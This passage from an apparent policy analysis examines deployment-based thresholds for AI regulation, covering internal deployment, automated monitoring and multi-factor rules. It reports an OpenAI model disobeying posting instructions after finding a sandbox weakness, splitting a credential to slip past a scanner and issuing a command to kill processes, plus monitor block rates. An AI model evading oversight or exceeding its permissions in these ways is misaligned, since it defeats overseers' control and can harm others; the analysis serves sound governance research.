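Regulators of driverless cars have spent longer dealing with what systems may do unsupervised and what they do in practice. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one and for offering cars to the public. A company therefore has to apply before it removes the safety driver, and the public knows which stage it has reached. Each permit covers particular conditions, such as certain roads and speeds, and a company that tests without a driver must still keep a communication link to a remote operator. The department can suspend a permit, as it did with General Motors' subsidiary Cruise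 in October 2023.

A permit for agents could work the same way, but it would be harder to enforce. Anyone can see whether a car has somebody in the driver's seat, but a shop can switch off human approval of its agent's actions with one setting, and nobody outside would notice.

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often test drivers had to take over from the software. The numbers were hard to compare, because a company could lower its count by testing on quiet streets or by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. A rule that counted interventions in agents' work would have the same flaw. It would have a worse one if fewer interventions meant lighter duties, because supervisors would then have a reason not to intervene.

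A person in the driver's seat may not be supervising the car. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive.

### Automation bias and nominal approval

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be correct. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

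*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found that novices and experts make the same errors. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, so telling the shop's employee to be careful probably wouldn't solve her problem. People monitored automation least well when other tasks competed for their attention, as they would for someone in charge of 20 agents. Most of this research concerns cockpits, control rooms and similar work, so it can't be used to estimate error rates for refunds or software.

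Approval may become a weaker check as agents improve. If one refund in a hundred is wrong, the employee comes across an error every ten minutes. If one in 10,000 is wrong, she comes across one about every 17 hours, or roughly once in two working days, so she has less reason to expect one.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second reviewer helps less if both see the same confident recommendation and each relies on the other.

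A threshold could easily make things worse. If duties began after 30 minutes without human input, a developer could have its agent ask "Continue?" every 29 minutes. If they depended on the share of actions approved, the shop would choose the first arrangement in the table over the second. If they depended on the number of agents per supervisor, the shop could add names to the duty list. All three responses take little effort and barely change the risk, and they leave an employee to take the blame for mistakes she had six seconds to find.

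Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, and says they should instead be able to monitor it and step in when it matters. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, because constant approvals make its product less attractive. The research on automation bias still supports its objection to blanket approval, but gives less support to monitoring as the alternative, because people are bad at monitoring machines that are mostly reliable.

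A better rule would impose duties on any system permitted to take listed consequential actions without prior review. A company knows before launch whether it has given a system that permission. A company that claimed an exemption because people review those actions would have to report how much time they have for each review and show that they catch mistakes. It could test them by adding wrong actions to the queue and blocking any they approved. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using X-ray machines that sometimes show a weapon that isn't in the bag. If the shop planted 100 wrong refunds in a month and its employee caught 60, her true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. An employee who approved everything would catch none, and the shop would lose its exemption.

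## AI systems used only inside the company that built them

AI developers run some agents that no outsider deals with, to write software, analyse data or design the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Outsiders may not hear about such an agent's mistakes, whereas customers will complain if the shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds. Internal deployment is the hardest case for a rule based on users or sales, because both can be zero while the system uses a great deal of compute, has wide access and works unsupervised for hours.

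### What is different about internal use

Stix and colleagues, mostly at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describe three ways internal systems differ from public products. An internal system may have fewer safeguards and more permissions. Staff and other AI systems have privileged access to it. The company uses it for its most valuable work, especially AI research.

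*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives examples of how internal systems can have weaker safeguards and broad access. Companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal system may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Employees may also be able to rewrite its standing instructions, so a malicious or careless employee could redirect it. Companies accept weaker safeguards partly because they know who the users are. This is reasonable as a protection against misuse by strangers, but it doesn't address the risk that a model misbehaves without being asked to.

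Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally first, and never to release some of them. A company whose AI speeds up its own research gets further ahead, which gives it a reason to sell less access to it. When they wrote, Stix and colleagues had little evidence of how companies used such systems, and said nothing public showed whether internal systems got less scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some details.

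### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

"Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI developed to rate how far AI automates more than sixty research tasks. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

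Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The models worked from Slack messages and other internal records. Levels 3 and 4 differ in how closely someone supervised the task, and such records are thin evidence of that. Outsiders can't repeat the ratings without the records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of metrics, including capital's share of research spending, because tests of models' capabilities may not reflect how much companies automate in practice or whether human oversight keeps up.

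At Anthropic, most of that oversight is automated. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system analyses finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Some automation is unavoidable, since reviewing each decision for one minute would take about 22,000 people working around the clock. But the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through.

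Anthropic uses fairly little of its research compute for safety. The share was about 6% in a sample week in July, or 12% for research carried out by AI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

### OpenAI's pause in internal use

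OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and used the method.

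In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner. A safeguard that checked actions one at a time could have allowed each step.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the misses to be low severity. One of them was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which failed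 only because it timed out.

After these tests, OpenAI restored limited access. On 20 July, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since. The same day, it discovered that its agents had probably been involved in the Hugging Face attack described earlier. That attack came from a separate evaluation, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the report.

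### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper studied the EU's rules, the laws in California and New York, and a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps. It may be unclear whether a rule covers internal use. Companies assess their systems at set points, but the systems keep changing. Regulators also know little about internal systems beyond what companies report.

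| Rule | Coverage of internal use | When companies report | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Explicit for large developers, but "extensively" is undefined | Every three months, and within 15 days of a serious incident | Confidential summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same, for models with a link to New York | Every three months, and within 72 hours of a serious incident | Confidential summaries and a register of developers |
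| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probable, but untested | After serious incidents and changes that the provider considers material | A general safety framework, and possibly a detailed report on the model |
| US federal bill | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant deployment covers only external release | On request | Code, training data and model parameters |

New York finalised the RAISE Act after Kwon and Casper wrote, so some details of its entry may have changed.

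California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, then add separate duties for internal use. A large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review those assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. "Extensively" could refer to how long the model runs, how much work it does or how heavily the company relies on it. Because California's heavier duties also depend on revenue, a well-funded company with no revenue could train a model above the compute threshold and use thousands of agents to develop its successor without having to send the state summaries of its risk assessments.

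The EU's rules cover internal use less directly. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development does not qualify for this exemption. The Act's rules for models, however, apply when a provider places a model on the market. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A frontier model that only its developer uses is therefore probably covered, though recitals are not binding.

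It is less clear what information the Commission would receive about internal models. Companies that sign the code of practice submit a detailed report when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal models, regulators mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, signatories should have to submit the detailed report for internal models too. They don't reconcile these two readings, and a company would have reason to prefer the one that requires less reporting.

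On timing, Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, by training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change seemed worth reporting. SB 53 normally requires a summary every three months but lets the developer set another reasonable schedule. OpenAI's model could have misbehaved, lost access and returned to use between two such summaries. The EU code is better in principle because it lists new tools and more inference compute as possible reasons to update a report, but the provider still decides whether a change is material.

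The information gap is worst under the federal bill. Officials could demand a model's code and parameters, but they would first have to know which company to ask, and they could not learn that from a model used only inside the company. New York's register partly solves this problem by identifying developers, but it does not identify their internal systems. California protects certain employees who report concerns, while Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the New York act.

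Neither state requires a company to provide the evidence behind its summary. METR (2026) showed why this matters when it reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

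### Applying the deployment quantities

Deployment compute measures internal use directly. 30,000 agents running the model in the earlier example would take between 15 days and about a year to use 10^25 FLOP, depending on how the rule counted their input. Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on cumulative inference compute as an alternative to a rule based on a system's purpose. The limit would be harder for a company to game, and it would restrict how long the company could run a valuable model before meeting security requirements. Kwon and Casper warn that such a limit may not track risk. The company would also have to separate inference from training in its records, as it would under a minimum share for outside customers.

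Counting users would miss almost all internal systems, because even a few thousand employees are far below the threshold of millions of users that the Joint Research Centre study suggests.

Internal systems vary widely in how much personal data they process. An agent that writes training code may need none, while another system may process more than most public products do. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's statement that Grok, his company xAI's model, would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. The people who wrote those posts would count towards a data threshold even if they had never used Grok.

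A scale based on internet access can understate how much access an internal agent has. The agent may have no internet connection but still have permission to start training runs or change its successor's code. The six grades described earlier don't distinguish that permission from permission to run any other program. A threshold meant to cover AI research would need a separate grade for training or altering other models.

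Measures of supervision depend on the company's logs and on whether automated monitors count as supervisors. Automated monitors review 100% of actions on Anthropic's platform before they take effect, but the share reviewed by people is unknown.

Time between human inputs is hard to interpret too. A study of Anthropic's workforce by two of its economists and two outside researchers found that agents' working hours outnumbered employees' six to one, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. But the same study found that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* If waiting time were included, one hour of unsupervised work would be counted as five. A regulator could correct for this only with logs that recorded the waiting separately.

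### Trade secrets and ordinary research

Companies have good reason to worry about disclosing how they use AI internally. Rivals could learn from their methods, and a regulator's files could be exposed through a security breach or a freedom-of-information request. An unreleased model may also be more valuable than anything on the market, which would make it a target for foreign governments.

Kwon and Casper reply that other industries have solved similar problems. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins. AI regulators would need secure facilities and expert staff, which take time to build. The information needed for deployment thresholds is less sensitive than that needed for a full technical review, because total compute, the number of agents and a list of permissions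 reveal little about how to build the model. Anthropic has voluntarily published some of these figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. According to the website Globaia, METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic from the inside, with internal data and scores for unreleased models. Such access is evidently possible when a company agrees to it, but a company that chooses its evaluators can also end the arrangement.

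The objection that regulation would slow research is harder to answer. A team may create and discard a dozen variants of a model in a day. If each variant needed a risk assessment, the team would run fewer experiments, including safety experiments, which sometimes require a model without safeguards or one deliberately trained to misbehave. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line between research and operational use would burden legitimate research. They also point out that a system can be both an experiment and part of the company's daily operations, so a broad research exemption could let a company avoid the rules by calling everything research.

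One proposal is to base duties on what a system does: whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Reduced safeguards alone would be a poor trigger, because that rule would cover many safety experiments. A variant that runs for an afternoon on a few isolated chips could stay exempt, whatever its safeguards, until the team gave it permission to change the company's code or start training runs. Because the company controls those permissions, it would know in advance when its duties began.

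Kwon and Casper also argue that internal oversight need not add much work, because companies already assess comparable systems before selling them. This is true of a model that the company will soon release anyway, but less so of one that changes every day, because the company would have to repeat assessments that a public product needs only once per version.

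## Combining several factors in one rule

A threshold on any one deployment factor misses systems that a threshold on another would cover. A user threshold misses a fleet of internal research agents, and a threshold on running compute misses a hospital's small assistant. A legislature that wants to cover both has to combine factors, and whether the rule joins them with "and" or "or" can affect which systems it covers more than where the thresholds are set.

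### Four ways to combine factors

- Any one factor suffices. Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer would break the law by exceeding either the cap on total compute or the cap on speed.
- All factors are required. California's heavier duties apply only to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned more than 500 million dollars in the previous year.
- Each factor earns points, and the duties begin at a certain score. Aguirre's risk tiers are a simple version.
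- A regulator decides after considering a list of factors, as the European Commission does under *Annex XIII* of the AI Act.

A rule that applies only when a system meets every threshold is easier to escape than one that applies when it meets any of them. A company has to get below only one threshold instead of all of them, and it will choose the easiest. The rule is also harder to enforce because the regulator has to establish every factor, and it may be unable to prove its case if outsiders can't check one of the figures.

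Exemptions can turn a rule where any one factor is enough into a rule where all are required. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from highly capable, general and autonomous AI. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human exempt AI that is weak, narrow, passive (barely able to act without a person), demonstrably safe or below a compute threshold. Because any one exemption is enough, a developer would face strict liability only if its system qualified for none of the five, which makes this an all-required rule.

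### The UK's categories of online service

The UK's Online Safety Act, a law on illegal and harmful content, joins conditions with both "and" and "or". The UK Government's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Threshold Conditions) Regulations 2025* (2025) combine user numbers with what a service lets people do.

| Category | Monthly active UK users | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, first route | Over 34 million | An algorithm affects which posts users see |
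| 1, second route | Over 7 million | The same, and users can forward or share posts |
| 2A | Over 7 million | A search engine, other than certain specialised ones |
| 2B | Over 3 million | Users can send each other direct messages |

A service qualifies if it meets every condition in any one row. A forwarding function lowers the Category 1 threshold by 27 million users, presumably because forwarded posts can spread far beyond their first readers. An AI law could similarly set a lower user threshold for systems that take actions than for systems that only answer questions.

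Companies can respond by changing their products. A platform with 10 million users could leave Category 1 by removing its forwarding button, and would not return until it passed 34 million. If forwarding does spread harmful posts, the threshold has reduced the risk without anyone ordering the change. But if the company adds another feature that does much the same thing, it escapes the duties while the risk stays about the same.

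As of July 2026, the *Register of categorised services* kept by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, listed 11 services in Category 1, four in Category 2A and 24 in Category 2B. Uber Eats and the fitness app Strava are in Category 2B alongside the chat service Discord, because all three have enough users and a messaging function. ChatGPT's search function is in Category 2A. Ofcom has not found that the extra duties extend to the rest of the chatbot, whereas the EU designated ChatGPT as a whole under the Digital Services Act.

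Both routes into Category 1 require millions of users, so a small forum that encourages self-harm cannot qualify, whatever functions it offers. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that the thresholds leave out "small but risky" platforms. The Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley raised the same problem in committee and called the regulations disappointing (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Threshold Conditions) Regulations 2025 Debate*, 2025). The Act's basic duties on illegal content still apply to small sites.

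### Scores and lists

Aguirre assigns systems to tiers by counting how many of three properties they have. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out complex tasks in the real world without much human oversight; strongly general if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones outside its training; and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. Compute matters only in the top tier.

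| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, a kill switch and other safeguards |
| 4 | Compute above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

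A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

Because every property counts equally, very different systems can share a tier. A driverless car is in tier 1 for its autonomy, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is there for its intelligence, though only the car could hit a pedestrian. Aguirre lets regulators treat them differently, since the duties in tier 1 depend on risk and use.

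The tiers also depend more on what a system could do than on how a company deploys it. A system counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it work alone, so a hospital would not lower its AI assistant's tier by having a doctor approve every action.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, uses a more developed score. It rates the largest banks on five equally weighted categories: size, links to other institutions, complexity, cross-border activity and how hard their services would be to replace. Each bank's figures are measured as shares of a worldwide total, so the threshold adjusts as the industry grows. An AI score based on shares would not go out of date as compute grew, but the regulator would need figures from the whole industry, including companies that report nothing.

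*Annex XIII* lists seven criteria without weights or a pass mark, so the Commission decides how many of them must indicate systemic risk. This makes the decision hard to game but leaves providers unsure whether they will face the heavier duties.

### Five systems under three rules

Suppose a regulator wants companies with risky deployments to report incidents and pay for an independent safety assessment. It chooses five thresholds:

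- Compute: at least 10^25 FLOP a year to run the system.
- Users: at least 5 million a month.
- Data: stored sensitive data about at least 10,000 people.
- Access: the ability to act through accounts, run code on other machines or control equipment.
- Supervision: permission to take consequential actions without prior review.

It then considers five hypothetical systems. A chatbot with 50 million users stores their conversations, many of which mention health, and can read web pages but not act on them. A developer runs 30,000 research agents internally. A hospital assistant with 400 users reads and updates the records of 60,000 patients, and a doctor approves each change. A warehouse's robots move pallets inside a fence and stop if anyone opens the gate. Finally, 3,000 firms each run the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to answer questions from 2,000 customers.

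| System | Compute | Users | Data | Access | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Research agents | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital assistant | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warehouse robots | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model, at each firm | No | No | No | No | No |

The compute entries come from the earlier examples, in which the chatbot would use about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year. The research agents would use 5.7 × 10^25 counting their output and the fifth of their input that is not cached, but would fall just short of the threshold counting only their output.

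Suppose the regulator scores each system, giving one point for compute, two each for users, data and access, and three for supervision. The duties begin at five points. Assume that every system except the fenced robots deserves the extra scrutiny.

| System | Any one suffices | All five required | Score of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | In | Wrongly out | In (5) |
| Research agents | In | Wrongly out | In (6) |
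| Hospital assistant | In | Wrongly out | Wrongly out (4) |
| Warehouse robots | Needlessly in | Rightly out | Needlessly in (5) |
| Open-weight model | Wrongly out | Wrongly out | Wrongly out (0) |

A rule that covers any system meeting at least one of the thresholds leads to the fewest serious mistakes here, but it would also cover every shop whose AI agent can log in to an account. A regulator with a small staff could spend most of its time on them.

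A rule that requires every factor covers nothing, because hardly any system that has many users also uses a lot of computing power, handles a lot of sensitive data, has broad access to other systems and runs without supervision. Requiring fewer factors doesn't necessarily help. A rule for systems that have 5 million users and can act without review would still leave out all five systems.

The score wrongly covers the robots and leaves out the hospital assistant. If the regulator moved one point from supervision to data, the hospital assistant would rise to five points and the robots would fall to four, correcting both mistakes. But no research on harm shows which weights are right, so a company that just reached the pass mark could reasonably call the result arbitrary.

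None of the rules covers the open-weight model, even though it has 6 million users in total. The any-one rule would cover it if the law added up users across firms. But nobody has that total, which would require figures from all 3,000 firms, and combining the factors differently wouldn't provide it.

A regulator using its own judgement could get all five right, since an inspector who visited the warehouse would notice the fence. But the inspector would first have to know that the hospital assistant existed. An any-one rule could solve this problem if it triggered only a light requirement, such as registration. The regulator would then choose which registered systems needed a full assessment. The rule would serve as a first filter for deployments, as Heim and Koessler want training compute to do for models.

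Another solution is to copy the UK's separate routes and design each around a particular kind of harm:

- 5 million users, for errors and biases that spread through a product's reach.
- Sensitive data about 10,000 people together with access, for leaks and damaging changes to records.
- 10^25 FLOP a year together with permission to act without review, for large groups of agents.

These routes cover the chatbot, the hospital assistant and the research agents, and leave out the robots. But the routes were designed to fit these five systems, so this result is only weak evidence that they would work for others. For example, a single agent that broke into power stations would use too little compute for the last route and might have no users or customer data.

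### Forecasts, staged duties and exits

User numbers, stored data and total compute are known only once a system is in use, so a regulator could require companies to forecast them. Suppose the threshold is 5 million users and a company forecasts 3 million, so it releases its product without extra duties. Two months later it has 8 million. The regulator can't easily tell whether the company misjudged demand or deliberately forecast too low to avoid the duties.

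A law could make the forecast binding, so that the company had to stop accepting new users at 5 million until it met the duties. Companies would then have little reason to forecast too low. But the rule would punish a start-up for unexpected success, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot turn users away.

Duties can also start in stages. Ofcom keeps a list of emerging Category 1 services, which have at least 25.5 million UK users, or 5.25 million if they also meet the other conditions of the second route. Each figure is 75% of the corresponding full threshold. In July 2026 the list contained Threads, Wikipedia, Messenger and iMessage. Being listed imposes no extra duties, but it gives companies and the regulator time to prepare.

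The time a service takes to go from a warning line to the full threshold depends on how fast it grows. A service that grows by 10% a month takes about three months to go from 75% of a threshold to 100%. At 50% a month it takes about three weeks, and a regulator that wanted three months' warning would have to start watching at about 30%. A warning line that works for established social networks may be far too high for a new AI product.

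The UK rules handle new services better than a plain six-month average would, because the average for a service less than six months old covers only the months in which it has operated. A chatbot that had 12 million users in its first month would count as having 12 million straight away.

An AI law could set the deadline for each duty according to how long it takes to prepare. Before release, a company would report its system's tools and permissions and forecast its number of users. Once the system passed a threshold, the company would have to start reporting incidents immediately but would have several months to arrange an independent assessment. The EU gave OpenAI about four months for ChatGPT. The drawback is that a service growing by 50% a month would be about five times as large after four months.

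Regulators can also be slow. The UK thresholds took effect in February 2025, but Ofcom did not send companies its provisional decisions until March 2026. When it published the register, it was still consulting on several of the extra duties.

Laws also differ on how a company leaves the regulated group. In the UK, a provider can ask Ofcom to remove a service from the group at any time, but must show a relevant change in the service or the regulations. Ofcom must remove the service if it no longer meets the conditions. Under California's SB 53, a developer that qualifies because of a model keeps the duties for that model even if later compute use falls below the threshold, according to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*. The revenue test is applied again each year. A developer that earned 520 million dollars in 2026 and 480 million in 2027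 would have the heavier duties in 2027 but not in 2028.

The conditions for leaving a deployment rule's scope should depend on whether the risk ends when the figure falls below the threshold. A company that disconnects its agent from a bank account could leave as soon as someone has verified the change. A provider that loses most of its users still has their data, so its data duties should last until it deletes that data.

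### Regulating large developers instead

Regulating companies as a whole is simpler than combining several factors in one rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies. Their sample text, which uses an illustrative figure, covers anyone who spent more than 1 billion dollars on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A law could instead count only spending on compute, or require both a certain level of spending and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

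The main advantage is stability, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. Regulators wouldn't have to decide what counts as a new model, whether failed training runs count, or what training compute means if models begin to learn continuously while in use. A developer could report at regular intervals on everything it trains, stores or runs, including systems that only its own staff use. Because planned spending counts, the developer would know its duties before training began.

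A company-wide rule can also address dangers that do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include a stolen algorithm, a disloyal employee who sabotages safety systems, and hundreds of small models working together. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug maker's actions, by contrast, usually don't make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

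Ball and Ramakrishnan object to regulating the uses of AI, partly because some dangerous flaws arise in training and a hospital or shop using the system is unlikely to find them. This objection also applies to deployment thresholds. They also criticise HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI with a material effect on decisions such as hiring. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Thresholds for users or data would spare that business. But if crossing any one threshold triggered the rule, and one of the thresholds was for access, the same problem would arise for any shop that let an agent issue refunds.

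US states have partly adopted the approach by adding a revenue test to their compute thresholds. In California, most duties apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million, but some apply to every developer above the compute threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York and Illinois, which enacted its law in 2026, use the same revenue figure. New York's threshold also requires the model's compute to have cost more than $100 million, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

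Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The safety frameworks these developers publish must also address risks from internal use, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

California's revenue threshold came out of political bargaining. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. That date was meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier committee analysis. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead,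 the state's technology department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature.

A developer can't easily escape the revenue test by splitting itself into smaller companies. The law's text, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines affiliates to include companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that banking and labour law already deal with this tactic. They count only five to ten US firms at the frontier, so an attempt would be easy to notice.

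Simple tests based on revenue or spending can miss a small developer with an influential model, which is why Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size. Revenue is the worse test for new developers, because a company that raises 3 billion dollars from investors and sells nothing has no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that company once it planned to spend a billion dollars in a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many models behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for that case.

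Of the five hypothetical systems, an entity-based rule would probably cover the chatbot and the research agents, and rightly exclude the warehouse. It would cover the open-weight model's developer only if that company was large enough. The hospital and the firm that supplies its assistant would most likely have no duties under the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for other rules on particular uses. Their approach is a good way to make developers responsible for flaws that arise in training, but regulators can't use it to identify which hospitals need to supervise their assistants more closely.

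### What experts think of thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In autumn 2024 the researchers invited 379 people, 268 of them from an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished.

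| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Different thresholds should play different roles and use different metrics | 1.13 |
| Some thresholds should use other factors, such as users, deployment context or release strategy | 0.94 |
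| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single threshold for training compute | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts disagreed most about whether any thresholds should use training compute. Respondents from the private sector slightly opposed using it to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The experts supported checking systems before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and after deployment (1.04), with weaker support for checking before training (0.46).

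The researchers also held a public consultation with 45 participants. Of these, 26 wanted other thresholds to complement training compute, and only three thought training compute was enough by itself. Fourteen suggested thresholds based on deployment context or the number of users, and 11 suggested thresholds based on autonomy.

These results support using several factors but give little guidance on how to combine them. The survey put users, deployment context and release strategy into one statement, so a respondent who agreed may have cared about only one of them. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether a rule should require one factor, all of them or a score. They also did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem more desirable. The experts answered before agents came into wide use, so their views on access and supervision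 may have changed.

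## Checking reported figures and testing whether a threshold works

In Schuett and colleagues' survey, the statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold. Outsiders mostly can't verify deployment figures. No one yet knows whether those figures predict harm, either. That is a separate problem, because a threshold could pick out the wrong systems even if a company reported its user numbers honestly.

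### Who holds which record

Up to four kinds of organisation take part in a deployment. Each keeps its own records, often for billing, and could vouch for different facts about the deployment.

| Organisation | What it records | What it could confirm | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs its own model | Tokens in each request, accounts | Total tokens and operations, API users | People who use a customer's app, and copies that others run |
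| Cloud company | Chip types, chip-hours, power, network traffic | The most compute a customer could have used | What the chips worked on, and chips elsewhere |
| Application provider | User accounts, the connectors it offers | Monthly users, tools switched on | Whether the same people use other apps |
| Customer | Passwords it supplied, stored files, approval queues | Access, data and supervision | How the model was built and tested |

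Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request and list stored input and reasoning tokens separately, according to Ansari. In the earlier example of 30,000 agents, the count changed by a factor of 26, partly because of how stored input was treated. A regulator could define how to count stored input without asking these companies to measure anything new.

Location records are less useful because they show which region handled a request, and a data centre in Virginia may process a request from Lyon. A rule that counts only EU users would need account or network addresses instead.

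Companies also delete their logs after a set period. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. Google's standard period is 90 days. An auditor who checks March's figures in December may therefore find totals but no requests to compare them with. A regulator could send auditors every month or make companies keep a reduced log, with account numbers and token counts but no text.

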